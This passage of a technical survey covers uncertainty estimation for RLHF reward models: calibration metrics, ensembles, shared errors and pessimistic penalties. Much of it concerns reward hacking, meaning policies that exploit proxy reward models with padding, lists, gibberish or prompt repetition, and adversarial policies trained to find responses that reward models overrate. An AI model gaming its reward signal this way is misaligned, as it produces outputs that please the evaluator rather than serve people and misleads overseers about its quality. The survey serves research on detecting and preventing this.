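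Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict a series of quantiles, the values below which given fractions of ratings should fall. For the 90% quantile, the loss makes an underestimate nine times as expensive as an equal overestimate, so the best fit leaves 90% of ratings below it. Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into bands with equal predicted probability. A conformal correction then uses ratings held out from training to decide how many bands an interval needs:

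1. For each held-out rating, find the smallest number m for which the narrowest block of m neighbouring bands contains the rating.
2. Sort these numbers. With 999 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, take the 900th.
3. For a new response, use the narrowest block with that many bands.

The interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover a policy's optimized responses. The interval's width mainly reflects how much ratings vary, with an overall allowance for the model's errors.

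Pan and colleagues tested how well predictions matched ratings on the half of each test set with the lowest uncertainty. On HelpSteer, their model explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40% for a deep ensemble, 37% for Monte Carlo dropout and 36% for a half chosen at random, without an uncertainty estimate. Each method selected its own half, so the percentages describe different sets of responses. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work and warn that severe shift during policy optimization may make their model's uncertainty intervals less reliable.

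| Method | Uncertainty captured | Training | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | Epistemic | J reward models, ideally from J pretraining runs | J passes through a full network |
| Ensemble of heads | Epistemic, for a fixed embedding | J small heads on one frozen network | About one pass |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Epistemic | J adapters on one frozen network | J passes |
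| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic, roughly | One model | One pass per random selection, or less if only the last layer varies |
| Bayesian linear head | Epistemic, for a fixed embedding | One linear layer and one matrix inversion | About one pass |
| Predicted mean and variance | Noise in judgments | One model, with numerical ratings | One pass |
| Quantiles with conformal correction | Mainly noise in judgments | One model, with numerical ratings, some held out | One pass |

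### How RewardUQ measures the estimates

*RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head under the same conditions. Its first measure is the expected calibration error introduced earlier. For n test pairs in groups with similar predictions, this is

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |f_b − p_b|,

where group b has n_b pairs, p_b is the average prediction and f_b is how often people actually preferred the response.

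The second measure concerns the intervals. The upper bound on the probability that people prefer y to y′ comes from the highest plausible score for y and the lowest for y′. *RewardUQ* groups pairs by this bound and computes the expected bound calibration error,

EBCE = Σ (n_b/n) · max(f_b − q_b, 0),

where q_b is the average upper bound in the group. If the bounds in a group average 70% but people prefer the response 75% of the time, the group contributes 0.05 times its share of the pairs. If the bounds average 90%, it contributes nothing. Lower bounds give the same total, because the calculation includes every pair in both orders. Intervals that always ran from 0% to 100% would have a perfect error of zero, so a low value only means that the intervals are wide enough on average.

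A ranking score therefore rewards intervals narrow enough to be useful. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses' scores do not overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

A hypothetical reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly. It is confident about 400 of those and 40 of the 200 it ranks incorrectly, so it scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. If its intervals had zero width, it would be confident about every pair and would score slightly more, 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40. The score can therefore favour a model that reports no uncertainty. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by choosing only among settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on validation data, and it acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs.

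### What RewardUQ found

The base models in the comparison are general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers fitted each method to three datasets, with roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. They used adapter ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout only with base models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require.

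The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but ensembles of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that use a frozen network improved greatly when that network was already a reward model. With general-purpose Qwen3, they did worse than the methods that adapt the network. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have obtained better results. Part of the gain comes from accuracy, because the Skywork reward models ranked more pairs correctly, which raises the ranking score even if the intervals are no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

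For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all experiments, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, but EBCE rose sharply for ensembles of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The low EBCE values also depend on the chosen bound widths, with c set to 2 for ensembles of heads and Monte Carlo dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

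These results are respectable, and RewardBench's responses are different from the training data. But they are a fixed set that was not selected for scoring highly on the reward model being tested. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of training a policy. This makes the comparison of methods cleaner, but an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench does not rule out a much larger error on an optimized policy's responses, as the invented example with the rare response B shows.

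Other recent tests have the same limitation. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots and reports an average gap of less than 3% between confidence and accuracy on benchmark pairs, after rescaling the score differences. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate on RewardBench 2.

### Calibration on shifted data

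A few studies have changed the test data on purpose. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model that had learned from English summaries of Reddit posts and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Averaged over the three languages, the results were:

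| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Changing the responses did far more damage than changing the prompts, which is bad news for RLHF, where optimization changes the responses.

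LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words in the summaries. As they changed more words, accuracy fell at once but confidence fell more slowly, so the reward model became overconfident. Once the text was nearly gibberish, confidence had fallen too, and the model was fairly well calibrated, more so than on the original summaries. Calibration was worst on moderately unusual text. Optimized responses are usually fluent, so they may well fall in the overconfident range. This evidence is thin because it comes from one early reward model and, as the researchers say, random word changes do not represent any real-world shift.

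They also tried to detect shifted pairs from the scores alone, flagging a pair as unfamiliar when its scores were low. A random pair with translated summaries looked less familiar than a random ordinary pair 73% of the time, but catching 95% of the translated pairs meant also flagging 71% of the ordinary ones. This method is especially unsuited to optimized responses, because optimization raises scores and would make overrated responses look more familiar.

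Later work has repeated the basic finding on accuracy. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrote the inputs of RewardBench and found large drops in accuracy across types and sizes of reward model, in many cases to below chance. Even when accuracy changed little, the reward models' scores often changed drastically.

Xu and colleagues directly tested an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They trained their pairwise model on 6,766 pairs and found higher uncertainty on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on data like its training set. RM-Bench combines subtle differences in content with misleading differences in style. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, so the estimate contained information about errors. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the model ranked only 45% of pairs correctly. The researchers then used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to rank the most uncertain 44% of pairs in the whole benchmark.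 This raised accuracy on the hardest part to 65%, compared with 59% when they chose the same number of pairs at random. Using DeepSeek-R1 for every pair raised accuracy there to 79%, so many of the smaller model's mistakes must have been on pairs with low uncertainty.

Errors can also depend on which language model wrote the responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution to a math problem will lead to a correct answer. The reward models consistently overestimated this chance, especially when weaker language models wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Recalibration removed most of the overestimation. Changing the language model causes more than a covariate shift, because the true chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution.

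*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a rare test during reinforcement learning, with a more favourable result. The reward is a language model judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and trained a policy of 1.7 billion parameters against it. They compared the rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run. The judge's ECE was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. So a judge can remain calibrated on a new policy, at least when answers are simply right or wrong. But the ECE weights all samples in the run equally, so calibration could be worse than it suggests late in the run, after the policy had changed, or on the highest-reward answers, which training reinforces.

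## Does the uncertainty estimate rise where the optimized policy finds errors?

Most of the tests so far measured uncertainty on responses collected in advance. Testing an estimate under optimization requires three measurements for each response the policy writes: its proxy score, its estimated uncertainty, and a gold score or human verdict. The estimate could be useful in two ways. Its average might rise as the policy begins to exploit the reward model, and a developer could use that rise to decide when to stop training. It might also be higher for overrated responses than for other responses from the same policy, which a developer needs in order to penalize or relabel particular responses. A rise in the average is the easier test to pass, because any quantity that grows with distance from the reference policy would pass it, including the KL divergence.

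### Disagreement on ordinary comparisons

Even without optimization, disagreement within an ensemble can predict error only weakly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Every member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own random final layer and trained on a random half of the data. The researchers used a separate reward model, trained on all the data, as the gold model. They drew the ensemble's training labels from the gold model's predictions so that they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison.

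The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated against human labels, so an ensemble can be well calibrated overall even when its members' disagreement is a poor guide to where it makes mistakes.

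The more recent *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) reports a somewhat better result for an ensemble of five preference models, which take two responses and predict the probability that people prefer the first. All five started from the same language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but each learned from about 10,000 comparisons that none of the others saw. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stood in for human judges. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble was right 92% of the time on the tenth with the lowest variance among the five predictions and 59% of the time on the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time. The closeness of the average prediction to 50%, which doesn't use disagreement between the models, separated wrong predictions from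 right ones slightly better, scoring 71% on the same test.

Such estimates can be used to choose which comparisons people should label. Gleave and Irving used their ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of more than 90,000. They tried selecting those with the highest variance, those with predictions closest to 50%, and those that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. Predictions near 50% are a poor basis for selection when they reflect real disagreement among people. The variance result is more surprising, since a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games.

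Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They also warn that selecting from an existing pool may understate the benefit of selecting by uncertainty, because newly written pairs could be more informative. *RewardUQ* cites later work suggesting that selection by uncertainty can reduce labeling costs.

### Reward models diverge during optimization

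Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data but disagreed about the outputs of an optimized policy. When the researchers used one model to pick the best of n responses, other models built on the same pretrained network scored the pick lower than that model did, and models from other pretraining runs scored it much lower still. Larger reward models did not close this gap. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant's answers.

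Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. During training on the summarization task, the researchers repeatedly sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Average agreement fell as training went on, especially when β was small and the two models came from different pretraining runs. So disagreement rises as the policy moves away from the training data. The results also support Gleave and Irving's suspicion, because reward models that share a pretrained network tend to overrate the same responses.

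Ensembles with more varied members chose better responses. With the largest reward models, summaries selected by an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs beat the reference policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, so they benefited from differences between members without using disagreement as a warning.

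Eisenstein and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, the "true" reward fell most often when the policy was trained against a single reward model and least often when it was trained against an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs. They measured the "true" reward with a larger reward model trained on the same data. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, they found more overoptimization, presumably because the larger reward model shared some of the smaller models' errors.

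### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which optimization changed the outputs and every member of the ensemble approved:

- A chat assistant began to answer with lists. About half of its answers took this form after training against the ensemble, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
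- The same summaries copied more of the original, and the longest sequence of characters that they shared with it also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles became much shorter when the reward was for factual accuracy.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, so the reward models had learned real preferences. Optimization then pushed length and copying far beyond anything in the comparisons. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a small change would reverse the prediction, but underestimate it far from the training data. An optimized policy can move into regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

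A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the preferred answer in the training data is often a little longer, and three reward models learn to add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 words. If one answer is 100 words longer than another, they predict that people will prefer it 69%, 73% and 77% of the time. Optimization then produces an answer that is 800 words longer than the other, so the predicted leads are 6.4, 8 and 9.6, and all three probabilities are above 99.8%. The disagreement in probabilities has almost vanished, even though the standard deviation of the predicted leads has grown eightfold, to 1.6. If people dislike the padding and the true lead is −1, the average predicted lead is too high by 9.

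Methods that account for distance from the training data could also miss this error. Eisenstein and colleagues expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness as ensembles, and they recommend methods that represent distance explicitly. But as in the earlier straight-line example, if a Bayesian linear head had length as its only input and was trained on enough comparisons between responses of ordinary length, its uncertainty estimate would be close to zero even for the 800-word difference.

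### Measurements during reinforcement learning

The best evidence in favour of uncertainty estimates comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They computed uncertainty from the last-layer embedding of a single reward model, much as the Bayesian linear head does. They used 13-billion-parameter gold models to label comparisons for one chat task and one summarization task, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on these labels and optimized policies against them for 1,500 steps, with β = 0 to provoke severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they recorded the proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty of each policy's responses.

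On both tasks, uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Zhang and colleagues also tried an ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, to match the size of the single proxy. The ensemble's disagreement followed the gap less closely, and on the summarization task it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models did not help. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models had learned the preferences less well. If so, one good reward model with a lightweight uncertainty estimate may be a better use of memory than several poor ones.

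These measurements show that uncertainty can warn that a training run is going wrong. They are less informative about individual responses. The gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow during training, and uncertainty could follow this trend without identifying the worst responses at any one stage. The gold models also came from the same family of language models as the proxies, so the experiment may have missed errors that they shared.

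Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a similar pattern on much weaker evidence. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, with KL coefficients of 0.31, 1 and 2.38. They optimized each against three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on grade-school math problems. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and their measure of accumulated overoptimization rose in the same order, at 31, 43 and 146. But three policies would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. The measure, which compares changes in reward relative to their starting values, is also unstable, and for one policy the gap reached minus three million.

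The policy with the highest reward-model disagreement also produced the responses whose embeddings were closest to the reward models' training data. This result needs testing in larger experiments. If it holds, embedding distance and disagreement are not interchangeable measures of uncertainty.

### Policies trained to find disagreement

Instead of waiting for an ordinary policy to find errors, researchers can train one to look for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. In the simulated version, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labels the comparisons, and two proxies with 8 billion parameters learn from them with different random seeds. The adversarial policy then receives the reward

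r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), with λ usually above 1,

provided that the first proxy's score r₁ is higher than its average for the starting policy's responses. The policy therefore learns to write responses that the first proxy likes and the second strongly dislikes.

The proxies' disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score on responses from the starting policy, so it was almost useless for judging their quality. On the adversarial policy's responses, the correlation was −0.70. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement is informative, but small differences in disagreement are mostly noise.

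The correlation is probably stronger partly because the reward favours responses that the second proxy rates as bad. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response had an above-average proxy score and a gold score nearly two standard deviations below average. Attacks on training prompts succeeded 93% of the time. When they weighted the two proxies equally, so that only the difference between their scores counted, the success rate fell to 16%. A very low score from one model was a much better sign of a bad response than disagreement alone.

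These responses are also stranger than the ones RLHF usually produces. The researchers also optimized a policy against the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 3% of its responses met the same standard for success, and many were good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The correlation of −0.70 may therefore not hold for an ordinary overoptimized policy.

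The method also worked on three large reward models trained on real preference data. Human judges confirmed the error in 79% to 100% of the adversarial pairs, compared with 18% to 24% for ordinary overoptimization. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, as expected from a method that searches for disagreement.

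To train a new reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with a good response from the starting policy, automatically labeled the adversarial one as worse, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best performance rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses resembled one another. The procedure took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

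Formenti and colleagues train two policies, a Leader that answers a prompt and a Follower that reads that answer and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower for raising the variance of the five preference models' predictions and the Leader for lowering it. The Leader keeps changing so that the Follower can't rely on quirks of a fixed set of answers. After 500 training steps, the average variance on new prompts had risen from 0.005 to 0.014.

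The researchers then set a threshold that 10% of comparisons from the untrained policies exceeded, and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge 1,600 comparisons from each pair of policies. The share of comparisons that both exceeded the threshold and reversed the judge's preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Their other figures make it possible to work out how reliable the signal was (approximate values are calculated from the published percentages):

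| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons above the disagreement threshold | about 10% | about 32% |
| Ensemble wrong, all comparisons | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Ensemble wrong, above the threshold | about 44% | 29.7% |
| Ensemble wrong, below the threshold | about 33% | about 14% |

The ensemble's disagreement distinguished right from wrong predictions better after the policies were trained. The error rate above the disagreement threshold was about twice the rate below it, compared with 1.3 times before training. Someone looking for errors to relabel would therefore find them more often among the flagged comparisons, but about half of the ensemble's errors were still below the threshold. The ensemble also made fewer errors overall on the trained policies' answers, perhaps because the untrained policies wrote pairs of similar answers that were harder to rank. Formenti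 and colleagues have not yet tested whether labeling the flagged comparisons and retraining makes the preference models more robust.

Both methods train a policy to cause disagreement, so they tend to find errors that an ensemble can reveal. RLHF with an ensemble usually rewards a high average score instead. The average is highest when all the members overrate a response, and then they may not disagree.

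### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this problem mathematically. Suppose each of J reward models gives a response its true reward plus an error, rⱼ = r + eⱼ, once all scores are on the same scale and any constant for the prompt is gone. The errors average zero over the policy's responses, each has variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score is then

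s² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J,

while the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is

s² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The two add up to s². For models that are equally accurate individually, less disagreement therefore means more error in the average.

Their main theorem gives the consequences for best-of-n sampling. If the system returns the response with the highest average score out of n, the expected amount by which that score exceeds the true reward is at most

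√(2v · log n),

and the expected loss in true reward, relative to the best of the n candidates, is at most twice that. When errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the mean error from the first formula. The following values are for five reward models with s = 1 and n = 1,000:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Bound on the overestimate |
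|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.7 |

The theorem assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with a suitable variance, and that candidates come from a distribution fixed in advance. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors remain unbiased and meet the same limit on large errors, given everything the search has already seen. They point out that this condition can fail when the policy is trained on the scores, so the bound does not cover the RLHF training loop.

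Real reward models seem to share many errors. In one test, four models had about as much independent information as 1.5 models with uncorrelated errors. Adding members to an ensemble does not remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

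If the ensemble members' errors are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations for every response, their disagreement about a response is statistically independent of the error in their average score. Disagreement becomes a useful signal when some responses are harder for the members to score than others, so that their individual errors and their shared error grow together. This probably happens when members have learned different rules from limited data and a response is unusual enough for those rules to conflict.

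Agreement is much harder to interpret. Suppose five reward models all give response B from the invented example a score of 2. The scores would be the same whether B's true reward were 2 and the models were right, or it were −1 and they all overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding any amount to a response's true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. No calculation that uses only those scores can detect the change, however many models there are.

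Finding shared errors therefore requires an outside judge that doesn't share them. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judge is merely noisy, its noise looks like an error common to all the reward models. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this problem. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need help finding shared errors.

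Selecting comparisons by disagreement therefore directs people to errors on which the reward models differ and leaves shared errors unlabeled. A random sample from the optimized policy would include a common response such as B whether or not the reward models agreed about it.

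## What happens when the policy is penalized for uncertainty?

Developers can use an uncertainty estimate to lower the reward of uncertain responses during optimization, which is meant to make the policy less likely to produce them. Researchers call this pessimism, and it takes less labor and time than relabeling responses. It can't correct errors that every reward model shares, since those produce no disagreement, but it might prevent the policy from exploiting other errors. Developers already have a cruder tool for that, the KL penalty, so pessimism should be compared with it.

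### Three rules and one formula

Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning an ensemble's scores r₁, …, r_J into a single reward:

- the mean, r̄
- the lowest score, min rⱼ
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λu²

Averaging the ensemble's scores does not penalize disagreement, so one member that badly overrates a response can still raise its reward. Taking the lowest score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. The variance rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and the developer chooses its weight, λ.

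Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p, for example the score of an ensemble member picked at random. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution q to make the expected reward low, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between q and p. The penalized reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

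r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) }.

The solution repeats the step that gave the optimized policy. Let q* be proportional to p · exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. The expression in braces then equals

β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

and its first term is zero when q = q*. Therefore

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change p, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, a series expansion gives

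r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) is exact.

Optimizing against member j alone would multiply a response's probability by exp(rⱼ/β), up to a constant. The mean rule uses the geometric mean of these factors, the exact formula uses their harmonic mean, and the worst-member rule uses the smallest.

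A correct probability distribution over rewards would not need a penalty, because its mean would already be the best estimate of the true reward and, as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, safe to optimize. An ensemble's mean does not have these properties, because the ensemble's members extrapolate where data are thin instead of defaulting to a cautious guess. Penalizing disagreement among the members is a rough correction for this.

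### Ten members and one response

Suppose ten members score a response, eight giving it 2 and two giving it −1. The mean is 1.4, the lowest score is −1, and the sample variance is 1.6. The other two rules depend on β:

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

At β = 1, the variance rule penalizes the response too little because it ignores the skew in the scores. At β = 0.25, it gives the response a reward below every member's score, which no weighted average of those scores could produce. At the same β, before normalization, the mean rule multiplies the response's probability by about 270, while the exact formula multiplies it by 0.09.

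Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the higher terms are worse. In small ensembles, the exact formula is too lenient on average and, when β is small, very sensitive to a single low score.

Linking λ to the KL coefficient is harder to defend in practice. With β = 0.01, a value Coste and colleagues used in training, the variance rule would set λ to 50 and turn the mean of 1.4 into −78.6. Coste and colleagues instead used a λ of 0.1 or 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* keeps the two penalties independent.

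If all ten members wrongly give the response a score of 2, the variance is zero and every rule returns 2.

### Ensembles in training

Coste and colleagues labeled comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained ensembles of five proxies from a shared pretrained model. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

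With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 candidates (8.4 nats), all three rules raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% with noisy labels. The mean rule has no penalty but also produced these gains, so much of the benefit came from averaging out the members' independent errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that if the members are unbiased, the remaining shortfall in true reward shrinks as 1/√J, where J is the number of members. The penalty helped with noisy labels, where the gold score eventually fell with the mean rule but not with the two pessimistic ones.

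In PPO, a harder test, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization during 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy trained on noisy labels, preventing it required a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), and the resulting policy had a considerably lower gold score. The pessimistic rules still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

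Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human-labeled data. They compared four ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus one standard deviation. The differences were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The more conservative rules did slightly better only on summaries of Reddit posts with the smaller reward models. The overoptimization that remained with ensembles in their reinforcement learning runs may also reflect longer training. They trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each value of β, whereas Coste and colleagues followed policies over a fixed number of steps, which may miss a later decline if the policy is still changing when the run stops.

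### A worst case for the whole policy

The rules so far penalize each response separately. Zhang and colleagues propose a less conservative method, AdvPO, which looks for the reward function that would be worst for the policy as a whole. Their reward model computes a score as φ̂ᵀe, where e is the response's last-layer embedding, and the comparisons leave a region of plausible weights around φ̂. Let ē be the average embedding of the policy's responses. The lowest average reward within the region is then

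φ̂ᵀē − b · √(ēᵀM⁻¹ē),

where b is the size of the region and M summarizes the training embeddings, much as H did for the Bayesian linear head. Penalizing responses separately would subtract the average of b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), which is never smaller.

For example, suppose M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the policy writes two responses equally often, with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each response has an uncertainty of about 1, but their average embedding, (1, 0), has an uncertainty of only 0.1, because any error in the second weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount. If optimization pushes all responses in the same direction, such as towards greater length, the errors don't cancel and the penalty remains.

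The full version of AdvPO measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses, which limits the penalty on a policy whose average embedding is close to theirs. In the gold-model experiment where ordinary PPO overoptimized, AdvPO kept a high gold reward at a small KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on human preference data and judged the results with a combination of GPT-4 and human labels. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, leaving out ties:

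| Opponent | Chat: win / loss | Summaries: win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, applied to each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| Penalty from a LoRA ensemble | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

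On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also has the reference responses, so much of the improvement probably comes from those responses. But the uncertainty penalty also seems to help. When applied to each response separately, without reference responses, it beat standard PPO by 50% to 30% on summaries and by 33.5% to 27% in chat.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

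Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, dispense with a separate uncertainty estimate. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further to minimize

(average score of best-of-n responses) − (average score of reference responses) + w · (loss on the comparisons).

Best-of-n selects responses with the current reward model, so this training lowers the rewards of the responses that model scores highest. The last term, with weight w, keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. Overrated responses that the comparisons do not support should therefore lose their scoring advantage.

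The researchers tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the reward model. A larger language model compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
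| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO produced a good policy with PET and a useless one without it. This is striking because PET had trained the reward model against best-of-64 sampling, which moves only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, while PPO moved 114 nats. Yet the best pessimistic policy was barely better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The case for PET is stronger on a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the model that labeled the training data also judged the outputs. PET with PPO scored 98.3 on this task, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

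### Measuring how unusual a response is

Other recent methods keep an explicit penalty but use a single reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response and estimates uncertainty from how much these distributions overlap. It subtracts this uncertainty from the reward during RLHF and reports less exploitation of the reward model and a better final policy.

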